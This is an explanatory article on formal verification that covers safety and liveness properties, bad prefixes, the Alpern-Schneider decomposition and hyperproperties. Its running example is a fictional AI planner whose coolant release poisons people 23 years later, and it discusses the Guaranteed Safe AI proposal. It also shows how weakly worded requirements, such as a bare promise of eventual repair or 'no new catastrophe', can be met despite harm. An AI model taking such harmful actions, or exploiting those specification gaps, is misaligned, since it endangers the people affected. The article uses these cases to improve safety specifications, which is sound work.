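# Safety, liveness and finite bad prefixes in specifications of delayed harm

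## What are safety properties, liveness properties and bad prefixes?

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a system behaves as its designers require. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a formal statement of the requirement, and a person or program checks the model against the statement. Many requirements concern behaviour over time. For example, a lift must never move with its doors open, and it must eventually answer every call. Computer scientists call the first requirement a safety property and the second a liveness property. The exact difference is whether a finite recording can prove a violation. If a lift moves with its doors open, a recording up to that moment is proof. But no recording, however long, can prove that the lift will never answer a call, because it might still come.

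The division between safety and liveness was developed for computer programs, and it is harder to apply when years pass between an action and the harm it causes. "No catastrophe ever results" sounds like the rule about the doors, but whether it is the same kind of requirement, and whether anyone could check it early enough for the answer to be useful, depends on details that the usual slogans ("nothing bad happens", "something good happens") leave out.

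### Where the distinction came from

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties for programs in which several processes run at once. It informally defines a safety property as a statement that something will not happen, and a liveness property as a statement that something must happen. Lamport wanted proofs because such processes can interleave their steps in too many ways to test them all.

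Lamport's first example is a buffer with room for b messages. One process puts messages in and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport proved it by showing that it holds at the start and that no single step of either process can make it false. The proof is valid even if one process runs forever and the other never gets a turn. But to prove a liveness property, such as that every message eventually comes out, one must first exclude such executions.

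*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) describes a specification whose only requirement is that two processes are never in their critical sections (the stretches of code that only one process may execute at a time) simultaneously. This is a familiar trap, because a program in which no process ever reaches its critical section satisfies the specification.

Lamport (2024) explained in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that safety generalises partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and liveness generalises termination (the program does stop). The names came from Petri nets, a notation for concurrent systems, where they have slightly different meanings. Rigorous definitions came several years later. Lamport defined safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined liveness and slightly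 altered the definition of safety. Alpern and Schneider's definitions of both are now standard.

### A coolant additive and its history

A fictional case makes the definitions easier to follow. An AI planner orders the release of a coolant additive, and the harm occurs 23 years later.

| Year | Event | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI planner has workers release the additive | a |
| 5 | Last year in which cleanup works | |
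| 9 | The breakdown product is measurable in groundwater for the first time | w |
| 23 | Mass poisoning | c |
| Later, perhaps | Engineers restore the water supply | r |

Time moves in steps of one year. The *state* of a year records which of the four letters are true in that year, so there are sixteen possible states. The cleanup deadline has no letter because it is a fact about which histories are chemically possible, not an event.

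A *trace* is one complete history of a system and its surroundings, written as an infinite sequence of states s₀s₁s₂… Alpern and Schneider called this an "execution", and represented a program that stops by repeating its last state for ever. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) defended using infinite sequences even when monitoring running systems, arguing that the behaviour goes on without end and only the observation of it is finite. Groundwater fits that description rather well, because an aquifer's history has no final year.

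The finite part of the trace that people have seen at a given time is a *prefix* of the trace. At the end of year 8, the prefix consists of nine states, s₀ to s₈. The first contains the letter a, the other eight contain no letters, and nobody reading them would see anything wrong.

A *property* is the set of traces that a requirement allows. A system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. For example, "mass poisoning never happens" is the set of all traces in which no state contains c.

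### Always, eventually and until

Writing out infinite sets by hand is hopeless, so verification uses a small language for them, temporal logic. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted it from the tense logics that philosophers had developed. Three operators do most of the work:

- **G p** ("always p"): p holds now and in every later year.
- **F p** ("eventually p"): p holds now or in some later year.
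- **p U q** ("p until q"): q holds now or in some later year, and p holds in every year before that.

The sign ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Pnueli counted the present as part of the future, so "now" appears in each reading. F can be defined using G, since F p is the same as ¬G¬p. Saying that p is not always false means that p is true at some time.

For the coolant, G¬c requires that mass poisoning never happen, and F r requires that engineers eventually restore the supply. Operators can nest, so G(c → F r) requires that engineers eventually restore the supply after every poisoning.

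Logicians call the until operator strong because p U q requires q to happen eventually. The English word "until" is weaker: "no swimming until the lifeguard arrives" doesn't imply that the lifeguard will arrive. For example, ¬c U w can be read as "no mass poisoning until the breakdown product is measurable". The coolant trace satisfies this formula, because w arrives in year 9 and no poisoning comes earlier. But a trace in which the planner never orders the release and the water stays clean for ever *violates* it, because w never happens.

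None of the three operators includes a deadline. F r is true of a trace in which engineers restore the supply in year 24, and also of one in which they restore it in year 24,000. Pnueli knew this. He wrote, in effect, that whether a system will respond within ten milliseconds or ten seconds belongs to a further domain of questions, which he left aside.

### Safety: a bad thing that is beyond remedy and has a date

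Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety uses a little notation. Let σ and β stand for infinite sequences of states, let σᵢ stand for the first i states of σ, and let σᵢβ be the trace that begins with σᵢ and continues with β. Then P is a safety property if and only if

∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

This means that if a trace violates P, then it has a finite beginning, its first i states, such that every trace with the same beginning also violates P, whatever states follow.

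One of the formula's two conditions on a "bad thing" is that it must be *irremediable*, which "for all β" expresses. Suppose that engineers restore the supply in year 30 and nobody ever falls ill again. The trace still contains a c in year 23, so it violates G¬c. Whether something is irremediable depends on the requirement and has little to do with how grave the damage is. A trivial spill is irremediable for the rule "no spill ever", but mass poisoning is *not* irremediable for the rule "from some year onwards the water stays drinkable for ever", because good years later can satisfy that rule whatever came before.

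The phrase "there is an i" also requires the bad thing to happen at an *identifiable point*. For G¬c on the coolant trace, the smallest such i is 24, the number of states from year 0 through year 23. A trace on which nobody ever restores the supply violates F r, but the violation doesn't happen in any particular year.

A bad thing can be anything that meets these two conditions, even something that isn't visible in a single state. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is first-come-first-served, where the bad thing is serving a request while an earlier one is still waiting. Detecting this requires knowing the order of events, which a prefix contains.

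*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) introduced the term *bad prefix*. A finite sequence is a bad prefix for a property if none of its infinite continuations lies in the property. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. Every finite extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, so usually only the shortest one matters. The bad prefixes of G¬c are exactly the finite records that contain a poisoning, and the shortest bad prefix of a trace ends in the year of its first poisoning.

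A prefix can be bad before anything looks wrong. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)), which requires that in every state, either p holds or the next state satisfies both q and not q. No state can satisfy both, so the prefix is bad as soon as p fails, though someone reading the record may need some thought to see why.

In that example, logic alone rules out every acceptable continuation. Chemical facts cannot make a prefix bad under this definition, because β ranges over *all* infinite sequences of states, including those that no real aquifer could follow. After year 5, cleanup no longer works and the poisoning will in fact occur. Yet the record up to year 8, or even year 22, is not a bad prefix for G¬c, because it has a logically possible continuation in which c never appears. The first bad prefix ends in year 23, when the harm occurs.

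### Liveness: no prefix is hopeless

With α standing for any finite sequence of states, P is a liveness property if and only if

∀α: ∃β: αβ ∈ P

P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that brings it into P. Alpern and Schneider quoted Cicero on this point: "While there's life there's hope." A liveness property therefore has no bad prefix.

F r is a liveness property. So is G(c → F r), since a single restored year after the last poisoning satisfies it. Other examples are termination and starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often. Starvation freedom shows that a good thing may be spread over the whole of time, whereas a bad thing has to happen at some definite point.

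Alpern and Schneider argued that no looser definition of liveness would do. If some prefix had no acceptable continuation, that prefix would itself be a bad thing, and the property would be partly a safety property. They also considered stricter definitions, including absolute liveness, which requires that any trace in P can follow any prefix and the result still lies in P. G(c → F r) is not absolutely live. A trace with no poisoning and no restoration satisfies it trivially, but adding one year of poisoning to the front of that trace violates it. Since G(c → F r) obviously requires something good to happen, the stricter definition excludes too much. Alpern and Schneider also pointed out that "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined notions, and that it would be naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition captures them.

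The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the set of all traces, which forbids nothing. Many properties are neither, such as ¬c U w. It is not a liveness property, because any record in which a poisoning occurs before w is a bad prefix. It is not a safety property either, because a trace with neither c nor w violates it without having a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider proved that every such property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

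Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. To prove safety, one argues by invariance, as Lamport did with the buffer, showing that the condition holds at the start and that each step preserves it. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that measures the distance to the good thing and shows that this quantity cannot keep shrinking for ever without the good thing happening.

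### Good prefixes, guarantee properties and finitary properties

A finite record can establish that a property is satisfied as well as that it is violated. A *good prefix* for a property is a finite sequence all of whose infinite continuations lie in the property. If every satisfying trace has a good prefix, the property is a *guarantee property*, in Manna and Pnueli's term. Kupferman and Vardi, like many others, call the same class "co-safety". F r is a guarantee property because the first year of restored supply satisfies it, whatever happens in later years.

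A property is a safety property exactly when its complement, the set of all remaining traces, is a guarantee property. The complement of G¬c is F c, "mass poisoning happens at some time", and any bad prefix for G¬c is a good prefix for F c. G¬c has no good prefix, so no finite record can confirm that mass poisoning will never happen. Even after a thousand years without c, the next state could contain it.

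Guarantee and liveness are easy to confuse, because both fit the phrase "something must happen". Amjad and colleagues remark that Lamport's informal notion of 1977 could be read either way. ¬c U w is a guarantee property but not a liveness property, and on the coolant trace the record up to year 9 is a good prefix. G(c → F r) is a liveness property but not a guarantee property. It is a rather extreme case, because no finite record is either good or bad, so a monitor can never reach a definite answer. The argument is adapted from one that Amjad and colleagues give for a formula of the same shape, about requests and acknowledgements. Any finite record can continue with poisoning in every year and no restoration, which violates the requirement, or with a restored supply in every year, which satisfies it. Formulas of the shape G F s, "s happens infinitely often", also have no good or bad prefixes,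 and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) lists them as neither safety nor co-safety.

At the opposite extreme are requirements on which a verdict always arrives by a fixed date. A *finitary property* is one for which some number n exists such that the first n states of any trace settle the question, one way or the other. "No mass poisoning from year 0 through year 30" is finitary with n = 31. On the coolant trace the verdict comes early, in year 23, and on no trace does it come later than year 30. (Manna and Pnueli use "finitary property" differently, for a set of finite sequences.)

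The finitary properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties, which *On Bounded Specifications* derives from topology. If the first n states always determine whether a trace satisfies the property, then every violating trace has a bad prefix and every satisfying trace has a good one. The converse is less obvious because it requires one deadline for all traces, while safety and guarantee together only ensure that each trace is decided at some time. It holds because the number of possible states is finite. The undecided records form a tree in which each record branches into at most sixteen one-year extensions. If this tree were infinite, then by Kőnig's lemma it would contain an infinite path, which would be a trace that is never decided. No such trace exists, so the tree is finite, and its depth gives the deadline.

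Dates also matter to a small difference between Lamport's definition of safety and Alpern and Schneider's. Lamport assumed that repeating a state a finite number of times doesn't change whether a trace has a property. That is sensible for programs, where a repeated state is only a pause, but when each state stands for a year, each repetition adds a year. Inserting eight extra copies of the year 10 state into the coolant trace moves the poisoning from year 23 to year 31, so "no mass poisoning through year 30" changes from false to true. Alpern and Schneider made no such assumption, so their definition also covers requirements that count years.

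### Guaranteed safe AI

The planner in the example fits a scheme that people have seriously proposed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative guarantee, in the strongest case a formal proof, using three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable ("safety" here is broader than in Alpern and Schneider's sense). A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For the planner, the world model would have to include the chemistry of the additive and the people who drink the water, and G¬c would be a natural candidate for the specification. Delayed harm matters for this scheme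 because its specifications can cover outcomes in the world as well as the system's outputs, and those outcomes can be slow to appear. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and their definition sets no time limit on those effects. They also expect testing alone to struggle to provide guarantees over long horizons, because conditions drift away from those of the test. The certificate is most useful before the release, when the record of the world is at most one state long. That state is neither a good prefix nor a bad prefix for G¬c, so any verdict has to come from the world model.

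## How does a requirement about delayed harm split into safety and liveness?

Requirements in plain English often mix safety with liveness. "Engineers must restore the water supply before any poisoning occurs" forbids poisoning before the supply is restored (safety) and requires engineers to restore it eventually, perhaps much later (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. Their short proof also shows how to find the two parts, so we can work out how much of any requirement about delayed harm a finite record could refute.

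### The decomposition theorem

The *safety closure* of a property P, written cl(P), is the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for P. A trace in cl(P) may violate P, but nobody could prove the violation from a finite record, because every prefix still has some continuation in P. For example, the closure of F r ("engineers eventually restore the supply") is the set of all traces. It includes even the trace on which they never restore the supply, since at every date they still might.

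The closure is the smallest safety property that contains P. This takes three steps:

1. P lies inside cl(P). If a trace satisfies P, then each of its prefixes has a continuation in P, namely the rest of that trace.
2. cl(P) is a safety property. A trace outside cl(P) has a bad prefix for P. Every other trace with that prefix is outside cl(P) for the same reason, so the prefix is bad for cl(P) as well.
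3. No smaller safety property will do. Let S be any safety property that contains P. A trace outside S has a prefix with no continuation in S, hence none in P, so the trace is outside cl(P) too.

If P isn't a safety property, the closure is too generous, because it includes traces that violate P without ever showing it. Another property has to remove them. Write ¬cl(P) for the set of traces outside the closure, and let

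L = P ∪ ¬cl(P)

L leaves out exactly the traces that are in the closure but not in P. Intersecting it with the closure therefore gives back P:

cl(P) ∩ (P ∪ ¬cl(P)) = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ ¬cl(P)) = P ∪ ∅ = P

The last step is to show that L is a liveness property, which means that every finite record α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L, because L contains P. If α has no continuation in P, then α is a bad prefix for P, so every continuation of α lies outside cl(P) and is therefore in L.

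Once a record has a bad prefix, meaning that it has violated P beyond remedy, L allows any continuation. This is harmless because the closure already excludes those traces, but L can look very strange when read without the closure.

Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, wrote the proof in terms of the closure and ¬cl(P). They also showed that cl(P) is the strongest safety property that can appear in any split of P, and that L is the weakest property that can be paired with a safety property to give P. Suppose that P = S ∩ Z, where S is a safety property and Z is any property. S contains P, so by step 3 it contains cl(P). Any trace of Z that lies in cl(P) therefore also lies in S, and hence in P, so Z lies inside L. They credit Martin Rem with an earlier version of the result and point out that this split suits automated verification.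 Safety is often easier to check than liveness, so it helps to put as much of the requirement as possible into the safety part.

For a pure requirement the split is trivial. If P is a safety property, it equals its own closure and L is the set of all traces. If P is a liveness property, its closure is the set of all traces and L is P.

### The distance between two histories

Alpern and Schneider's own proof uses topology, the part of mathematics that deals with closeness and limits. They took the idea from Gordon Plotkin. To apply it to traces, one needs a way of measuring how far apart two traces are. If two traces agree on their first n states and differ on the next one, let the distance between them be 2⁻ⁿ, as Amjad and colleagues do. (The exact formula isn't important. *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* uses 1/(n + 1), and everything below works equally well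 with that.)

The coolant trace can be compared with one that is the same except that the poisoning never happens. The two traces agree on the 23 states from year 0 to year 22, so the distance between them is 2⁻²³, or about one eight-millionth. If the poisoning came a year later, the distance would be half as large. A long latency therefore makes the distance between a catastrophic history and a harmless one extremely small, but never zero.

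A sequence of traces *converges* to a trace t if the distances to t shrink to zero, which means that the traces agree with t on longer and longer prefixes. A set of traces is *closed* if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets:

- Let P be a safety property, and let traces in P converge to t. Every prefix of t is then also a prefix of some trace in P, so t has no bad prefix, and t must be in P.
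- Let P be closed, and let t have no bad prefix. Every prefix of t then has a continuation in P. These continuations converge to t as the prefixes get longer, so t is in P.

F r is not closed. For example, engineers might first restore the supply in year 30 on one trace, in year 300 on the next, in year 3,000 on the next, and so on, with nothing else happening on any of them. These traces converge to one on which nobody ever restores the supply. G¬c is closed, because traces without poisoning cannot converge to a trace with a poisoning in year k. Traces close enough to that one would agree with it through year k, so they would contain the poisoning too.

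A set is *dense* if every trace, in the set or not, has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. Traces are close when they share a long prefix, so a set is dense exactly when every prefix has a continuation in the set, which is the definition of liveness. Alpern and Schneider used this to show that L is a liveness property. If L weren't dense, some prefix would have all its continuations outside L, and so inside cl(P) but outside P. Removing those traces from cl(P) would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which is impossible because cl(P) is the smallest safety property containing P.

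Any intersection of closed sets is closed, so a specification that combines safety requirements, such as one that forbids a hundred kinds of catastrophe, is still a safety property. The intersection of two liveness properties, however, may not be a liveness property. F G¬c means that from some year onwards there is no more poisoning, and G F c means that poisonings recur forever. Both are liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. According to Alpern and Schneider, Plotkin was unhappy with their definition of liveness for this reason.

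### A proof that starts from finite records

In 2026, Amjad and colleagues proved the theorem in a different way, by asking which of the finite records available to an observer settle a question. Their term *definitive* prefix for P means a good prefix, "just without any moral judgement". The *guarantee kernel* of P is the set of infinite traces that have a definitive prefix for P, which are the traces on which an observer could at some point confirm that P holds.

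The rest of P consists of traces that satisfy P although no record ever confirms it. Amjad and colleagues call such a set a *morbidity property*, the complement of a liveness property. No finite record can guarantee that a trace belongs to it. If all the continuations of some record were in the rest of P, they would all satisfy P, so the record would be definitive for P and its continuations would belong to the kernel instead. Every property is therefore the union of a guarantee property and a morbidity property.

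The original theorem follows from applying this result to the complement of P, the set of violations, and then taking complements. The union becomes an intersection, the guarantee property becomes a safety property, and the morbidity property becomes a liveness property. This may be the more natural route for delayed harm, because it begins by sorting violations by whether any record ever proves them. The safety part excludes the violations that some record proves, and the liveness part excludes the rest.

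Amjad and colleagues checked all the definitions and proofs in their paper with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The development takes more than 2,900 lines. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem after four decades, so the practical gain is mainly a library that others can build on. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) published an earlier part of it as *Definitive Set Semantics for LTL3* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs.

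### Two liveness properties can add up to a prohibition

Another theorem in Alpern and Schneider's paper states that, if there are at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) describe this theorem as "lesser-known" in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*.

The coolant example has sixteen states, so choose two of them: the quiet state, in which none of the four letters is true, and the restored state, in which only r is true. Let Q be the set of traces on which every year is quiet from some year onwards, and let R be the set of traces on which every year is in the restored state from some year onwards. Both are liveness properties, since any record can continue with quiet years for ever or with restored years for ever. No trace is in both. For any property P, it follows that

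(P ∪ Q) ∩ (P ∪ R) = P ∪ (Q ∩ R) = P ∪ ∅ = P

Adding traces to a liveness property leaves it a liveness property, so P ∪ Q and P ∪ R are both liveness properties. With P = G¬c, the two properties are "either there is never a mass poisoning, or from some year onwards nothing happens" and "either there is never a mass poisoning, or from some year onwards every year is a restored one". No finite record can refute either property, but together they forbid mass poisoning, because no trace can satisfy both of the alternatives that allow it.

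Henzinger and colleagues extended the theorem to quantitative properties, which assign each trace a value, such as its longest response time, instead of true or false. Rewriting G¬c as two liveness clauses is of little use for verification, because it replaces one invariance argument with two harder arguments about liveness. But it shows that the split between safety and liveness doesn't indicate moral importance. Liveness clauses can prohibit harms as well as require things that would merely be nice to have, and in this example two of them contain the entire prohibition on poisoning people.

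Naumovich and Clarke (2000), in *Classifying Properties*, objected to the terminology for a related reason. A system that never provides a requested service may well be behaving unsafely, yet the requirement that it eventually provide the service is a liveness property. They also gave two examples with the same "good thing". "The program must create a communication socket" is a liveness property, while "the program must create a communication socket before any disk access" is a safety property.

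The classification is not arbitrary, because G¬c has bad prefixes however its author writes it. Only the classes of the individual clauses depend on how the author writes the requirement, so the requirement should be classified as a whole.

A more realistic pair of clauses shows the same effect, and it matters for harm that nobody can undo. Consider

- G(c → G¬r): once there is a mass poisoning, nobody restores the supply in that year or ever after.
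- G(c → F r): after every mass poisoning, engineers eventually restore the supply.

The clause with G¬r is a safety property and could describe an aquifer that cannot be cleaned. The clause with F r requires eventual repair and has no bad prefix. The two clauses contradict each other on any trace with a poisoning, and both are trivially true on any trace without one. Their intersection is therefore exactly G¬c, which means that requiring repair where repair is impossible amounts to banning the harm.

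Dederichs and Weber, who criticised Alpern and Schneider's definitions, regarded this kind of case as an anomaly, because a liveness property ought to constrain only infinite behaviour and here it implicitly rules out finite records. Abadi, Alpern and colleagues (1991) agreed in their reply, *Preserving liveness*, that most reasonable specifications avoid this effect. Such specifications are *machine closed*, which means that the liveness part excludes no finite record that the safety part allows. (The split into cl(P) and L is always machine closed.) But Abadi and colleagues denied that one could or should avoid specifications that are not machine closed altogether, and they attributed the problem to the nature of liveness itself.

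The danger is that a system can obey the safety part at every step and still reach a state from which it can no longer satisfy the liveness part. A planner that checks only whether each year's record breaks the clause about the uncleanable aquifer will find nothing wrong with a release that leads to a poisoning, after which it cannot keep the promise of repair.

*Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* calls a property a *relative liveness property* of a system if every finite prefix of the system's traces can be extended to a trace of the system that satisfies the property. G(c → F r) is a liveness property among all logically possible traces. It is not a relative liveness property of an aquifer that people can poison but not clean, because no trace of that aquifer continues from a poisoning to a restoration.

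### Classifying sentences about the coolant

The table classifies six requirements that someone might impose on the planner.

| Requirement | Formula | Class | Bad prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mass poisoning ever | G¬c | Safety | Any record that contains a poisoning |
| No mass poisoning once the planner has ordered the release | G(a → G¬c) | Safety | Any record with a release and a poisoning in the same year or later |
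| Restoration within ten years of every poisoning | G(c → F r) with a time limit | Safety | Any record with a poisoning and no restoration in that year or the next ten |
| Every poisoning is eventually followed by restoration | G(c → F r) | Liveness | None |
| Poisoning eventually stops | F G¬c | Liveness | None |
| Restoration comes, and no poisoning comes before it | ¬c U r | Neither | Any record with a poisoning and no restoration up to that year |

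The formula G(a → G¬c) concerns only the order of events and would count a poisoning with some other cause as a violation.

F G¬c is a very weak requirement, because it demands only that the number of years with a mass poisoning be finite. Manolios and Trefler discuss a formula of the same shape, which holds when a certain symbol appears only finitely many times. A trace with a poisoning in each of the first million years satisfies F G¬c if the poisonings then stop for good. Any finite record could be followed by endless clean years, which would satisfy the requirement, or by endless years of poisonings, which would violate it. No finite record can therefore confirm or refute it, as Henzinger and colleagues note for formulas of this shape.

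The requirement ¬c U r combines safety and liveness, for the same reasons as ¬c U w. If a poisoning occurs before engineers have restored the supply, as on the coolant trace, the record through that year is a bad prefix. A trace on which neither event ever occurs also violates the requirement, but has no bad prefix.

The safety closure excludes the violations that have a bad prefix and nothing else. What remains is the property

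(¬c U r) ∨ G¬c

or "no poisoning before restoration". It allows a trace on which nothing ever happens. The liveness part L from the theorem excludes only the traces on which neither event ever occurs, so L is F(c ∨ r), "sooner or later there is either a poisoning or a restoration".

L looks strange by itself here, since a mass poisoning would satisfy it. The combination is harmless because the closure forbids a poisoning that comes first, but F(c ∨ r) would be a very bad goal if it were a team's only one. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) makes a similar remark about a shepherd who wants to shear her sheep at most once a year and to use their meat only at the end. The liveness part of that requirement is "unsafe" when taken alone, and testing the two parts independently sometimes causes problems.

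Fortunately, one can replace F(c ∨ r) with the stronger F r. If engineers eventually restore the supply and no poisoning comes before restoration, then ¬c U r holds, and the reverse is also true. The requirement is thus the intersection of

- **"no poisoning before restoration"**, (¬c U r) ∨ G¬c, a safety property, and
- **"restoration eventually comes"**, F r, a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider split "until" in the same way in 1985. L is the weakest liveness property that gives the original requirement when combined with the closure. Here, a stronger one also gives that requirement and is easier to understand.

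*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gives a method a computer can use to find the split. The method uses a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace state by state and accepts it if the machine visits an accepting mode infinitely often. (Modes are usually called states, but here a state is a year's record.) For ¬c U r the automaton needs two modes, *waiting* and *restored*, and only *restored* is accepting. It starts in *waiting* and stays there through years with neither c nor r. When it reads an r, it moves to *restored* and stays there forever. If it reads a c without an r while waiting, it has no move to make and rejects the trace.

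Deleting every mode that can't reach an accepting one, and making all the remaining modes accepting, gives the safety part. Here there is nothing to delete, and *waiting* becomes accepting. The new automaton accepts traces on which engineers wait for ever but still rejects those on which a poisoning comes first. The liveness part is the original automaton with an extra accepting mode, which it enters whenever it would otherwise have no move and then never leaves. This automaton rejects only the traces on which it waits for ever, so it accepts exactly F(c ∨ r).

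A contract that requires only ¬c U r places no condition on the years after engineers restore the supply. If they restore it in year 10 and a mass poisoning follows in year 40, the trace still satisfies the requirement. Adding G¬c rules out such traces. The result is equivalent to G¬c ∧ F r, whose safety part is "no mass poisoning ever".

### Late harm and permanent harm

G¬c is a safety property no matter how late the poisoning comes. If it came in year 23,000 instead of year 23, the shortest bad prefix of the trace would have 23,001 states, but the definition of safety doesn't limit the length of a bad prefix. Delay can't make G¬c a liveness property either, because a one-year record that contains a poisoning is already a bad prefix.

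Still, delayed harm understandably feels like a matter of liveness. Henzinger and colleagues explain safety and liveness with a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that watches a trace and keeps a list of the verdicts that are still possible. For the coolant trace and the requirements G¬c, F G¬c and G(c → F r), both "true" and "false" remain possible from year 0 to year 22. In year 23, "true" is no longer possible for G¬c, while both verdicts remain possible forever for the other two. During the latency, then, the list doesn't show which requirements are safety properties.

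A change of wording can do what delay cannot. Suppose that the authors of a specification reserve the word "catastrophe" for a mass poisoning that nobody ever remedies. "No catastrophe ever" then becomes

G¬(c ∧ G¬r)

which requires that there is never a poisoning after which restoration never comes. By the rules for "not", this is the same as G(c → F r), the promise of eventual repair. The sentence sounds just as absolute as before, but it is now a liveness property. Naumovich and Clarke describe a similar reversal. "This event never happens" is a safety property, but if it applies only to executions that go on for ever, it becomes a liveness property, because any finite record might belong to an execution that is about to end.

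"No catastrophe ever" is a safety property if a finite record can show that a catastrophe has happened, however late it comes. If "catastrophe" means something permanent, no finite record can show that one has happened, so the requirement has no bad prefixes. A promise to repair the damage eventually also has none, unless it comes with a deadline or repair is impossible. If an operator's licence contains only such a promise, inspectors could not show a breach even with a record of five hundred years of poisoning and no restoration.

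## What does "results from the AI's action" add to "never happens"?

G¬c forbids every mass poisoning, whatever its source. If an old landfill leaks into the aquifer and poisons people in year 12, the trace violates G¬c even if the planner never ordered anything. To guarantee G¬c, the planner would have to control the landfill, the farms upstream and everyone else who might contaminate the water. G(a → G¬c) has the same problem after a release, because it forbids every mass poisoning from then on, including those the release didn't cause.

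"No catastrophe ever *results*" is narrower because it covers only poisonings caused by the release. The usual test for causation compares what happened with what would have happened if the planner had acted differently, and a single trace doesn't contain that comparison. The coolant trace has an a in year 0 and a c in year 23. The trace could be identical in a world where the additive is harmless and the landfill poisoned everyone. A property in Alpern and Schneider's sense is a set of traces, so it can't forbid one of these histories and allow the other.

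### Requirements on sets of histories

In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider introduced requirements that can depend on several executions together. They model a system as the set of all traces it can produce. While an ordinary property is a set of traces, a *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces is one of those sets. For example, "the mean response time in each execution is under a second" is an ordinary property. "The mean response time over all executions is under a second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow execution is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

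Another of their examples is noninterference, a rule from computer security. It requires that users with a low security clearance would see the same things even if all commands issued by users with a high clearance were removed. If we replace the commands with the planner's orders, and what low-clearance users see with the record of poisonings, we get "the planner's orders make no difference to whether or when people are poisoned". That is close to what we want, though it would also forbid the planner from preventing a poisoning.

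Safety and liveness also apply to requirements on a system's whole set of executions. In a *hypersafety* requirement, the bad thing is a finite set of prefixes. Any system that can produce all of them violates the requirement, whatever else it can do. If the bad thing never needs more than k prefixes, Clarkson and Schneider call the requirement *k-safety*. A *hyperliveness* requirement has no such bad thing, because for any finite set of prefixes, some system that can produce them all satisfies the requirement. A limit on the mean response time over all executions is an example, since adding an execution with many quick responses can always lower the mean.

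### No new catastrophe, or no earlier one

Pair each history in which the planner acts with a *baseline*, the history in which it acts in some specified other way, such as never ordering the release, while the landfill, the weather and other outside conditions start out the same. Write c₁ for a mass poisoning in the actual history and c₂ for one in the baseline. Two natural readings of "no catastrophe results" are

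- **No new catastrophe**, F c₁ → F c₂: if a poisoning occurs in the actual history, one also occurs at some time in the baseline.
- **No earlier catastrophe**, (¬c₁ U c₂) ∨ G¬c₁: no poisoning occurs in the actual history before the first one in the baseline.

They sound similar, but the definitions put them in different classes.

A pair of actual and baseline histories violates "no new catastrophe" if people are poisoned in the actual history and never in the baseline. Suppose we have finite records of both, with a poisoning in year 23 of the actual history and none in the baseline's first thousand years. The pair would still satisfy the rule if the baseline continued with a poisoning in the next year. Any finite collection of finite records can be extended in the same way to satisfy the rule, so the rule is hyperliveness and no such collection can refute it.

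If a pair of histories violates "no earlier catastrophe", there is a first year n in which people are poisoned in the actual history although the baseline has been clean through year n. The two records through year n prove the violation, whatever happens later. For the coolant, n is 23, so the proof is two records of 24 states each. The rule is therefore a 2-safety property, provided that the records show which histories belong together (a label in the first state would do). Its formula has the same structure as "no poisoning before restoration", with a baseline poisoning in place of the restoration.

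The argument about "no new catastrophe" assumed that anything could still happen in the baseline, but a world model can rule out some futures. If the model contains no way for the aquifer to become poisonous without the additive, the first actual poisoning is enough to show a violation. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) treats the general case, in which a monitor that uses knowledge of the traces a system can produce may reach verdicts that are impossible from observation alone.

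A model with an unreliable landfill has the opposite effect. Suppose that in every year of the baseline the landfill has one chance in a thousand of poisoning people, independently of other years. Over an infinite future, the baseline then contains a poisoning with probability 1, so the planner can release whatever it likes and almost surely comply with "no new catastrophe". "No earlier catastrophe" avoids this, but it treats bringing a disaster forward by a year the same as bringing it forward by a millennium. Both rules also depend only on the first poisoning in the baseline, so a small one in year 2 would excuse a much larger one in year 23.

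### Only one of the two histories ever happens

Clarkson and Schneider showed how to check k-safety with ordinary safety methods. To check "no earlier catastrophe", an engineer runs two copies of the world model side by side, one with the planner's action and one with the baseline action, and treats each pair of states as a single state. The rule is then an ordinary safety property of the combined system. The engineer can prove it as Lamport proved the claim about the buffer, by showing that every step preserves "either c₁ has not yet occurred, or c₂ already has".

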